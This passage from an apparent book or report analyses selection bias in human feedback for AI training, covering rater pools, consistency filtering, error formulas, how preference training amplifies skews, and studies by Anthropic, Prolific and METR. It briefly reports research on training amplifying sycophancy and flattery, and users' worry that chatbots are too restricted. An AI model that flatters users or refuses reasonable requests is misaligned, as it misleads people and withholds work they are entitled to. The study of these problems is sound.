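Payment should bring in people who would never vote for fun. The best-documented paid group is the roughly 40 contractors who judged answers for InstructGPT in 2022. They were mostly English-speaking and worked on almost entirely English data (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone who would use their models or be affected by them. If the contractors had split the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the judgments, so one person's opinions can matter a great deal in a group this small.

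OpenAssistant, a 2023 public project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, had some 13,000 volunteers. If they had shared the work equally, each would have had far less influence than one of 40 paid raters. But a larger group is not necessarily more representative. Hardly anyone who objects to chatbots would volunteer to help build one, whereas a contractor might distrust AI and still need the money. A group of 40 paid raters could therefore include a sceptic more easily than 13,000 volunteers could, although the screening test might then remove them.

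Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they have to guess whether someone asking about a medication was frightened, busy or curious. They also follow instructions, and Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers and clients often decide which values the ratings should favour. A preference for short medical answers could therefore come from the raters or from their guidelines, and an auditor would need the guidelines to find out which.

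Anthropic and OpenAI now publish more about what raters do than about who they are, as with the crowd workers in Anthropic's system card. OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update describes its hands-on testers as experienced model designers who had absorbed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how models should behave. They are very good at noticing when a model breaks those rules, but they are about as unlike Maureen as a rater could be. To judge whether paid ratings represent a target population, an outsider would need to know at least how many raters there were, where they lived, how often they used AI and what tests they had passed.

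### Removing inconsistent raters

A paid rater also has to answer questions they have no opinion about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many recorded preferences are therefore not genuine. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Some had no view and answered to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in PRISM, an international collection of chatbot ratings. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

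Compulsory ratings include noise from people who don't care, while optional ratings lean towards people who care a lot. A developer could reduce both problems by asking everyone, offering "no preference" as an answer, and keeping those answers in the records. *What Wins a Vote?* dropped ties and turns without a vote, as earlier studies of style had done. This is reasonable for finding out what wins, but it removes the evidence of how many people had no favourite.

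Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to an AI model are, from 0 to 100. They found requests with similar meanings and checked whether each of 100 raters had scored them alike. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the researchers excluded the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

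The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The paper's abstract describes this as the effect of removing raters, but the results section reports it as the difference between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half as much. A developer who filters for consistency would still end up with a stricter model, perhaps without intending to.

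Part of this link could come from the scale itself. Someone who gives nearly every request a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can score two similar requests 20 points apart. A filter would then remove people who make finer distinctions along with those who aren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

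The experiment shows that a majority label can depend on who is in the group. It does not show that people who decline AI would have changed the labels, because everyone in PluriHarms had agreed to take part and the researchers removed the inconsistent raters afterwards. Removing raters at random would also change some verdicts. If six of eleven raters call a request harmful and two of the six leave, the majority changes to "not harmful" whatever their reasons for leaving. The 18.6% therefore needs to be compared with the share of verdicts that change when the same number of raters are removed at random.

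The raters' demographics, politics and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency. A developer therefore can't avoid inconsistent raters by hiring a particular kind of person, or predict from a rater's age or politics whether a consistency filter will remove them. The only way to find inconsistent raters is to ask people some questions twice. Anyone who filters raters this way should publish the labels both with and without the removed raters.

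## Calculating how large the error can be

Ghafouri and colleagues could drop raters from PluriHarms and recount the verdicts, but nobody can add the answers of people who never gave any. A developer can still calculate how much the missing answers could change a result, and what they would need to know about the people who didn't answer to narrow that range.

### The absent share and the difference

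Suppose a developer wants to know what share of the target population prefers answer A to answer B. Call the share of the population that is in the data s. Among those people a share U prefers A, and among everyone else a share N does. True support for A is the average of the two groups, each counted by its size:

true support = s × U + (1 − s) × N

The data show only U. Subtracting the true figure from it leaves the error:

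error = U − true support = (1 − s) × (U − N)

So the error is the share of people who are absent multiplied by the difference between the preference rates of present and absent people. In the imaginary town, 40% of adults were absent, and 32.5% of them preferred the long answer, compared with 73% of users. That difference is 40.5 points, and multiplying it by 0.4 gives the bias of about 16 points.

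Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 51% of American adults don't use chatbots, so the absent share is 0.51. Suppose 60% of users and 40% of non-users prefer A to B. Even a developer who asked every user would find 60% support for A, while support among all adults would be 0.49 × 60% + 0.51 × 40%, or 49.8%. The error is 0.51 × 20, or 10.2 percentage points, which is enough to change the winner from A to B.

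That example sits right at the tipping point. If 41% of non-users preferred A, it would keep its majority. A developer who knows only the users' figure can still work out where the tipping point is:

| Users who prefer A | A loses its majority among all adults if support among non-users is below |
|---|---|
| 55% | 45% |
| 60% | 40.4% |
| 70% | 31% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 100% | 2% |

If a developer knows nothing about non-users, true support for A could be anywhere from 29.4%, if none of them prefers it, to 80.4%, if they all do. That range is 51 percentage points wide, equal to the share of people missing from the data, and more ratings from users won't narrow it. Hardly anyone would believe either extreme, but narrowing the range requires evidence or an assumption about non-users.

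The error can be small even when many people don't respond. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite a 2008 compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between a survey's non-response rate and its measured bias. The difference between people who answered and people who didn't evidently varied too much from one question to the next for the non-response rate to predict the bias. So a company's announcement that it has doubled its rating rate is little evidence that its ratings are now more accurate.

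The error from some adults not using AI and the error from some users not rating responses can add up or cancel. For example, 49.8% of all adults and 60% of users might prefer A. If 66% of the users who rate responses prefer A, the ratings overstate support for A by 6 points among users and by 16.2 points among all adults. If only 50% of them prefer A, the ratings understate support by 10 points among users but happen to be almost exactly right for all adults.

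### How training enlarges the error

A 10-point error in a survey report stays the same size, but training can turn it into a much larger difference in what the model does, as the invented example shows.

Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives the gap between two answers' scores as the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. For users, the gap between A and B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 in favour of A. For all adults, it is ln(0.498/0.502), or about −0.008, which puts B slightly ahead.

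Training then maximises the average score minus the penalty for departing from the starting model. Liu and colleagues measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and multiply it by a number that sets the penalty's strength. Call that number β. The best solution has a simple form, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use to study how training treats minority preferences. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). With two answers this becomes:

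odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(score gap/β)

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the weakest of three penalties that Xiao and colleagues tried. Dividing the users' gap by 0.1 gives 4.05, and e^4.05 is about 58, so the trained model gives A about 58 times as often as B, or about 98% of the time. With the scores from all adults, the gap after dividing by 0.1 is −0.08, and the model gives A about 48% of the time. An error of 10 percentage points in the data therefore changes how often the model gives A by about 50 percentage points.

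| Strength of penalty (β) | Model gives A, trained on users' choices | Model gives A, trained on all adults' choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 49.6% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 48% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |

The error grows because training rewards the language model for raising its score, not for matching the users' 60% preference for A. From that 60%, the reward model learns to score A 0.405 higher than B. The language model's average score therefore rises each time it replaces a B with an A, and only the penalty limits the shift. The users' odds for A are 1.5 to 1, and a penalty of β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. Near an even split, each percentage point of error in the data moves the trained model by about 1/β points, which is ten points here.

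With no penalty, the model always gives the majority's answer, however small the majority. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a 51% to 49% split. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two groups of raters are almost equal in size, a tiny shift in their shares flips the model from never giving an answer to always giving it. If one group is more inclined to use chatbots than the other, self-selection could easily cause that shift.

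Training enlarges real majorities as well as false ones. Even if users are the right target population, 40% of them prefer B, and the model almost never gives it to them. Selection can also matter when it doesn't change the winner. If 45% of non-users preferred A, 52.4% of all adults would prefer it, so A would win either way. But a model trained on users' choices would still give A 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained on the choices of all adults.

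Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that in theory the model gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would prefer it. On Llama-2-7B, a small open model, this cut their measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. Kim and colleagues have a different method, which aims to give each group of raters influence in proportion to its size. Both would reduce how much training enlarges the error, but neither would correct the original error. A model that matched its raters perfectly would still give A 60% of the time, because 60% of raters preferred it, while 49.8% of all adults would.

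A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. This is even more sensitive to a skew, because the answer with the higher score is chosen however small the gap. Suppose the model is equally likely to write A or B and drafts six answers. With the users' scores, which favor A, the developer shows A unless all six drafts are B, so A appears 98.4% of the time. With scores from all adults, which favor B, the developer shows A only if all six drafts are A, which happens 1.6% of the time.

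#### How far to trust the 98%

The formula gives 98% under ideal conditions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula and notes that practical training methods approximate it when they run nearly to completion on a sufficiently flexible model. Developers often stop earlier, which reduces the enlargement. A real reward model also scores an answer partly by what it has learned from other questions, so 60% support on one question won't produce a gap of exactly 0.405.

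The equal starting odds are the least realistic assumption. When Xiao and colleagues drew two answers at random from a starting model, the model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other. If the starting model gave A just 1% of the time, training on users' choices would raise that to 37%, while training on all adults' choices would leave it at 0.9%. The selection bias still has a large effect, but the model no longer gives A almost every time. Shapira and colleagues point out that training barely changes a starting model where it already gives one answer nearly all the probability. For a broad choice of style, such as long or short answers, the starting probabilities may well be closer to equal than they are for two particular texts.

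Shapira and colleagues applied this reasoning to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. They proved that training increases a behaviour exactly when the starting model's answers that show it tend to carry more weight than its other answers, where an answer's weight is e^(score/β). They measured such gaps in several models and datasets, and the gaps produced a drift in behaviour in every configuration they examined. On their account, optimisation enlarges a bias that is already in the scores but doesn't create one. To find the source of that bias, we have to look at the people who supplied the judgments.

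### When there are more than two answers

Different groups of people prefer different answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters compare randomly chosen pairs and the data doesn't identify who made each choice, a single Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. Each group contributes to that average in proportion to its share of the comparisons, so changing who takes part can change the ranking.

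Suppose people fall into two camps, which differ in how they rank three answers to the question about the missed tablet: the long one, the short one and a refusal to discuss medicines at all. The trusting camp ranks them long, short, refusal. The wary camp, which includes Maureen, ranks them short, refusal, long. Suppose also, again as an illustration, that 70% of users and 40% of non-users are in the trusting camp, which would then make up 54.7% of all adults.

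| Answer | Borda count among users | Borda count among all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Long and reassuring | 70% | 54.7% |
| Short, ring a pharmacist | 65% | 72.7% |
| Refusal | 15% | 22.7% |

The long answer wins when only users' choices count, but the short answer wins by a wide margin when all adults' choices count, even though most adults, like most users, rank the long answer first. The long answer loses among all adults because the trusting camp ranks the short answer second, while the wary camp ranks the long answer last. To win in this example, the long answer needs the trusting camp to make up more than two-thirds of the raters. A developer who checked only whether including non-users would change which answer most people rank first would wrongly conclude that leaving them out made no difference.

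Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families. When the company asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, most say they would rather see something else. Training on these answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the money.

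Even if each group had the right share of the comparisons, the majority could outvote those students, because a comparison records very little about how much depends on the answer. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can use anonymous comparisons alone to reliably learn which answers have the highest average score across different types of people. The developer also needs some information about who gave which judgments.

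Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the outcome can get even when the raters are a fair sample of the population. They describe a single reward model as fitting a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. In their model, each person's satisfaction with an answer runs from 0 to 1. Suppose people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and each person makes one comparison. Then for some populations, every training method achieves only about 40% of the highest possible average satisfaction, even with unlimited data. This is a worst case, and ordinary populations may do much better. But it shows that correcting selection bias does not by itself maximize average satisfaction. They also note that leaderboards such as Arena's combine votes in effectively the same way as a reward model, so the mix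 of voters affects those rankings too.

### Why more ratings don't help

It is tempting to think that a skew will wash out once there are enough ratings. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why it doesn't, by rewriting the error as a product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that takes part. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's answers vary, and for a yes-or-no question it is never more than 0.5. The correlation, ρ, is measured across the whole population, between taking part and the answer a person would give. It is positive if people who would say yes are more likely to take part, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if there is no connection.

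This is the earlier identity in another form. In the example of users and non-users, ρ is 0.2, the square root is 1.02 and σ is 0.5, which multiply to the same 10.2 points. The advantage of Meng's version is that it allows a comparison with a random sample, whose typical error is σ divided by the square root of its size. Setting the two errors equal gives the effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data at hand:

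effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ²

The number of ratings does not appear in this formula. Suppose users rate 0.6% of a chatbot's answers, as at Google, so that a million turns yield 6,000 ratings. If ρ is 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.00604 ÷ 0.000025, or about 240. The developer learns no more about the million turns from the 6,000 ratings than it would from ratings of 240 randomly chosen turns.

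If half of all answers please the user, a correlation of 0.005 requires only that pleased users rate 0.64% of the time and displeased users 0.56%. The ratings would then show that 53.2% of answers please people, when the true figure is 50%. With so few people rating, ρ could not exceed 0.078 even if every rating came from a pleased user, so 0.005 should not be judged by the standards of ordinary correlations. In the previous section's invented example, disappointed users were about nine times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. That makes the size of ρ about 0.1, and the 6,000 ratings would be worth less than one rating chosen at random.

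Collecting more data in the same way shrinks the reported margin of error without reducing the bias. An analyst who treated the 6,000 ratings as a random sample would report 53.2% with a margin of error of about 1.3 points either side, a range that already excludes the true value. With ten million turns and 60,000 ratings, the effective sample size would still be about 240, but the reported margin would shrink to 0.4 points.

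A higher rating rate reduces the error if ρ stays the same, but a smaller ρ helps more. Because the formula squares ρ, halving it quadruples the effective sample size. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to persuade a few hundred randomly chosen users to answer than to attract thousands more volunteers.

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. A large pre-election survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters, meaning they were very slightly less likely to report their choice. With a ρ of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

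Developers cannot calculate ρ from their own ratings, because those ratings come only from people who took part. Meng could estimate it only because the true result was known after the election. When the true result is unknown, an analyst can at best try plausible values of ρ from similar data and see how much the conclusion changes. The formula also assumes that people's recorded answers are their real ones, so careless clicking is an additional source of error.

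### The vaccine surveys of 2021

The clearest real example comes from two very large surveys that tracked how many American adults had received a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine. Delphi-Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000, according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). At the end of May 2021, estimated uptake was 70% in Delphi-Facebook, compared with 53% in the official count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that Household Pulse was 14 points too high.

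A random sample of 250,000 people would have had a margin of error of about 0.2 points. An error of 17 points is what one might get from a random sample of about nine people. In a population of roughly 255 million adults, a ρ of only about 0.01 was enough to cause that error. Both big surveys had weighted their answers, yet a panel of about 1,000 people was more accurate than either.

The vaccination surveys show that a correlation of 0.01 can arise in practice, even when the survey is run by competent people who know about the problem. We can't infer the size of ρ for AI feedback from them, because getting vaccinated is different from preferring one chatbot answer to another. But the mechanism is at least plausible for AI as well. Someone who distrusts official advice may be slower to get vaccinated and less willing to answer a survey, much as Maureen's distrust keeps her away from both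 chatbots and studies of them. The survey organisers eventually learned how wrong they were because clinics count injections. There is no official count of how many adults prefer the short answer, so the error in AI feedback can't be checked in the same way.

### When absence does no harm

Missing people cause no bias when taking part is unrelated to the preference. In that case, U equals N in the first identity and ρ is zero in Meng's. Suppose a developer shows the rating buttons to one user in a hundred, chosen by lottery, and all of those users respond. Although 99% of users are missing, the only error left is random sampling error, because the lottery selects users independently of their preferences.

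Exclusion can also be harmless. If people without a suitable phone, such as Maureen's neighbour, prefer long answers just as often as everyone else, leaving them out only reduces the number of ratings. But this has to be true of each question separately. Non-users might agree with users about whether headings make an answer easier to read, but disagree about whether a chatbot should advise on medicines. The same ratings would then be sound for judging layout but biased for judging medical advice. Meng argues more generally that the quality of a dataset depends on what it is used for.

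A real bias may also have no practical effect. If 90% of users and 80% of non-users prefer A, true support is 84.9% and the ratings overstate it by 5 points. With equal starting odds and a penalty of 0.1, the trained model gives A more than 99.99% of the time whether it is trained on the 90% figure or the 84.9% figure. On a question that divides people almost evenly, the same 5-point error could change how often the model gives A by close to 50 points. A developer who can question only a few hundred non-users should therefore start with the questions on which users are closely split.

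## Testing whether the absent people want something different

To know which questions need non-users' answers, a developer has to find out whether absent people want something different from the people in the data. Researchers have compared volunteers with a representative sample, compared users with non-users in one survey, paid a broad range of people to judge models, and chosen at random who uses AI. The methods later in this list generally give stronger evidence, but they need more cooperation from people who may not want to take part.

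### Volunteers and the wider public

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by Claude about AI. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values. Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

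At about the same time, Anthropic commissioned the Public Record, a survey that could reach non-users (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, and their answers were weighted to match the population on state, age, gender, education and ethnicity.

With a figure for users and a figure for everybody, a developer can work out the figure for non-users. Rearranging the formula for true support gives:

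N = (true support − s × U) / (1 − s)

In the interviews, about 25% of North Americans raised jobs and the economy as a concern. In the Public Record, 64% of Americans were worried about job loss. If the interviewees were typical of the 49% of American adults who use chatbots, then reaching 64% overall would require 102% of non-users to be worried about job loss, which is impossible.

That is impossible, so the two percentages must measure different things. YouGov showed people a list of 20 harms, asked which concerned them and had them rate each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. The interviewees were asked what might spoil the hopes they had just described, and had to bring up jobs without seeing a list. As in Inflection's survey, people tick listed concerns that they would not raise unprompted.

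The Public Record helps check how much the question matters. Even among people who use AI at work every day, the figure was 54% when they saw the list. That is about 29 points above the interviews' 25%, so the absence of non-users can't explain about 29 of the 39 points between the interviews and the survey. Replacing 25% with 54% in the formula gives 74% for non-users, close to the 70% that the survey found among people who don't use AI at all.

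The answers about hopes are just as hard to compare. In the survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, while only 9% of interviewees mainly wanted a change in society, a category that includes curing disease. But Claude asked interviewees what AI would do "for you" and assigned each person one category, whereas the survey let people choose three hopes from a list of 17. So the gap isn't good evidence that Claude users are more selfish than the public.

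Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewees were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about their hopes first may have made them dwell on the positive. Anthropic also didn't reach people who have Claude only through an employer, because it doesn't offer its interviewer on Claude for Work. Some interviewees may have been more polite about AI because an AI was interviewing them.

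The interviews are better suited to finding out which questions to ask. About 12% of interviewees worried that AI is too restricted, slightly more than the share who worried that it is too agreeable. Someone who has never had a chatbot refuse a reasonable request is unlikely to think of complaining about restrictions, and a survey designer might not either. To test whether volunteers differ from the public, Anthropic could give the Public Record's questions, word for word, to a sample of its interviewees.

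### Users and non-users in the same survey

When users and non-users answer the same questions, most of these problems disappear. In the Public Record, 54% of daily users at work feared job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI. That gap is wide for this survey, in which Democrats and Republicans differed on job loss by only five points and the most and least worried states by 14. The gap is similar for fear of becoming unable to think without AI, which worried 46% of daily users at work and 62% of people who never use it there. If all users answered like the daily ones, a survey of users alone would understate the fear of job loss by about 8 points.

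On other questions, heavy use makes little difference. Anthropic uses the term "integrated users" for the about 6% of Americans who use AI every day both for work and in their personal lives. They were much less likely than the public to want AI development slowed or stopped, and they trusted AI companies more. Yet 74% of them thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all Americans. Their views on how heavily the government should act in eight areas, such as privacy and child safety, were almost the same as everyone else's.

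A developer who asked only these 2,717 enthusiasts about government involvement would have been three points out, about two of which could be due to chance. But the comparison is with the whole public, which includes lighter users as well as people who never use AI. If light users were more likely than average to support regulation and non-users less likely, the public average could still be 71%. The figure for people who never use AI would settle this, though it would cover only those who go online and belong to YouGov's panel, which excludes Maureen's neighbour and probably Maureen.

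The Public Record also asked respondents how much AI involvement they would want in their own job for each of 14 work tasks, a preference they can't express by choosing between two AI answers. On most tasks, a majority wanted none. Three-quarters thought AI did research at least as well as people do, but even on the tasks where respondents rated AI most highly, nearly half wanted no AI in their own work. Respondents were more willing to accept AI on tasks they thought it did well, so better answers would probably win over some of them, but far from all.

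#### Whether views decide use

The gap over job loss could mean that using AI reassures people, or that worried people stay away from it. Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to work with AI and show them its limits, and adds that several factors probably contribute.

Temperament is a more likely explanation for the gap than education. Nearly two-thirds of integrated users said they take up new technology before most people or as soon as they see its potential, compared with 30% of the public. People like that may have been optimistic about AI before they used it. Education on its own would make users the more worried group, because educated people are more likely both to use AI and to worry about losing jobs to it. That worry was nearly ten points more common among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those who had gone no further than high school.

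The answers about dependency fit either explanation. About a fifth of the people who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI vanished tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Relying on AI may have shown people that there was little to fear, or people who feared dependence may have avoided relying on it. It's also possible that people who depend on AI would rather not think about their dependence.

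Other evidence suggests that using AI doesn't always reassure people. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the interviewees whose work AI had sped up most were more concerned about losing jobs to it. Someone who sees a chatbot finish a day's work in ten minutes has some reason to worry. Using AI may therefore reassure people if they find it modestly helpful, but worry them if they find it extremely helpful.

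People's beliefs can also keep them from getting the experience that could change those beliefs. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, describe a "learning divide", meaning that people differ in how well they update their opinion of ChatGPT's usefulness. If Maureen never opens a chatbot because she thinks it can't help her, she gets no evidence about whether she is right.

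If using a chatbot changes people's views, potential users' current opinions are a poor guide to what they will want after a month of use. Those opinions are more likely to last if they determine whether people use a chatbot in the first place. In either case, non-users' current views deserve weight on decisions where everyone affected should count, such as how other people's medical letters are handled.

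### Paying a broad public to judge models

People's opinions about AI are only an indirect guide to which answers they prefer. Someone who fears losing their job to a chatbot can still choose the same answer as everyone else when comparing two recipes it wrote.

One experiment suggests that people who seldom use AI are harder to please. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who used AI tools at least weekly found the study's AI conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful and 0.49 more enjoyable than less frequent users did. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the regular users would have rated the conversations more useful than the average infrequent user did. A difference like this would bias thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings but need not bias comparisons between two answers, because someone who dislikes both can still prefer the same one as everyone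 else.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, a project in which the recruitment platform Prolific had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models. The project set recruitment quotas for 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, such as Americans over 55 and supporters of Reform UK. The results were then weighted to match census figures.

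Participants chose their own topic, and each message went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model overall or declared a tie. They also compared the models on four narrower qualities: how well each did the task, how it communicated, how smoothly it kept up with the conversation, and how trustworthy, ethical and safe it seemed. The work took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour.

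Age divided people most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Chance would shift ranks a little in any grouping, but it should not shift them twice as far for age as for ethnicity, so much of the age difference is probably real.

Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, also ranked first with the older group in both countries. Since young people use chatbots more, the feedback a developer collects from ordinary use would lean towards the tastes that favoured Magistral.

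Ranks exaggerate differences in taste. Many of the lower-placed models were too close to separate statistically, and when models are that close, a tiny change in support can move one several places. Prolific wrote in *HUMAINE*, an account of the first release, that differences between groups were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the rankings. That is true of Gemini's overall lead, but a developer who had tested only on young Americans would have chosen a different model.

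HUMAINE is much less informative about trust. When participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the results were ties, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that people chatting about a topic of their choice rarely raise anything that would test the models' safety. This is one of the questions on which absent people are most likely to differ, because the category includes reliability and Pew's non-users often doubted that chatbots' answers are accurate.

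#### One per cent and four places

By June 2026, HUMAINE covered 51 models and had 50,769 votes that picked a winner, cast by 23,707 people. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. It also reports that DeepSeek's models and the leading Qwen model, all from China, rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, and that the reverse is true for Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models.

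Prolific's explanation is that a person's country barely helps to predict their vote, but a slight national leaning, averaged over thousands of people, changes which model wins. Suppose 55% of Americans and 45% of Britons prefer answer A to answer B, with equal numbers of each nationality. Guessing each vote from the voter's country would be right 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Country would explain only 1% of the variation in votes, but the majority in each country would prefer a different answer.

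The same calculation applies to people missing from the data. Suppose instead that 55% of users and 45% of non-users prefer A. Whether someone uses AI would again explain about 1% of the variation in preferences. With 51% of adults absent, the feedback overstates support for A by about 5 points, enough to give the wrong winner. With equal starting odds and a penalty of 0.1, the training formula predicts that the model would give A about 88% of the time, compared with 49% if it had learned from all adults. A trait that barely predicts any one person's preference can therefore still seriously skew a model's training when everyone who has that trait is missing.

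Prolific's 1% figure describes the link between demographic traits and how engaged people were, measured by how much they wrote in optional comments. Prolific found a similarly weak link between those traits and people's style of judging, such as whether they preferred the winner on every quality or on just one. Neither engagement nor judging style is the same as which answer a person prefers, although Prolific later uses the 1% as if it described votes. The shifts in rank are better evidence about preferences.

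Knowing more about each person didn't help much in predicting votes either. Prolific's software could predict which model a person would choose about 66% of the time from the content of the conversations, and barely more often when it also had the person's profile and past judgments. The wrong predictions could reflect stable personal tastes that the software failed to detect, or people might choose differently if asked again. Prolific plans to find out by giving the same people the same comparisons twice.

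All of these results come from people who had signed up for online studies and agreed to spend 15 minutes with two chatbots. Their attitudes to AI may vary much less than the population's, and a trait that hardly varies can't explain much. Height, for example, is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, but it still matters in basketball. HUMAINE also used an AI model to warn people who sent low-effort messages, such as single words, and removed anyone who got three warnings. This rule removed fewer than 1.6% of participants, though some of them may have been newcomers who didn't know what to type.

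Prolific sells access to research participants, so it benefits when developers lose faith in open voting sites. It would also benefit if developers decided they needed detailed psychological profiles of their raters, which is where the company's research is now heading. But the finding that age and ethnicity predict so little is easier to believe because it is awkward for a business that recruits people by those traits.

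Prolific's next study will ask HUMAINE participants about their personality, tastes and attitudes towards AI. Prolific expects the answers to help predict how readily people pick a winner more than which model they pick. If wary participants prefer different AI responses from other participants, there will be a strong case for further research, but if they don't, we will still know little about people too wary to take part.

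Some faults in feedback would remain even with a broader panel. HUMAINE's participants were slightly more likely to choose the more flattering answer, even after Prolific controlled for the models' overall quality. An answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival would win about 53% of otherwise equal comparisons. Replacing ChatGPT's volunteer raters with this panel would not have removed the reward for flattery that contributed to the GPT-4o episode.

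### Randomly deciding who uses AI

Choosing at random who uses AI makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so people's earlier attitudes can't explain a later difference between them. But people can refuse to go along with the assignment. METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, had this problem when it measured whether AI makes programmers faster.

In METR's first study, from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI. METR (2026) describes a second study, begun in August 2025, in which 57 programmers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The ten programmers who had also been in the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with a range from 15%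 less to 9% more.

METR regards these results as unreliable because some programmers and tasks were missing from them. More programmers than before turned the study down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they were unwilling to do them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because the same job might take 20 hours by hand. Another participant completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

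In a hypothetical example, a programmer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If she withholds those four from the study because she would hate to do them by hand, the study will find a saving of only 10%, even if it randomly assigns which of the remaining tasks she does with AI. Because of this effect, METR thinks its results probably understate how much AI speeds these programmers up.

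The people missing from METR's study were enthusiasts. A trial that gave chatbots to non-users would instead miss people who object to AI, since they are unlikely to join a study that might require them to use it. Trials that take AI away lose enthusiasts, as METR's did, even when they aren't about work. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly chose which of 625 regular ChatGPT users had to stop for two weeks. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join, so the results don't cover anyone who would have wanted more money.

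METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and tasks chosen by the researchers. It could also assign each programmer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Programmers could then no longer withhold particular tasks, but those enthusiastic about AI would have even more reason to refuse the whole study. METR has also turned to surveys, which METR (2026) calls "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, noting that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

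#### Encouraging people instead of requiring them

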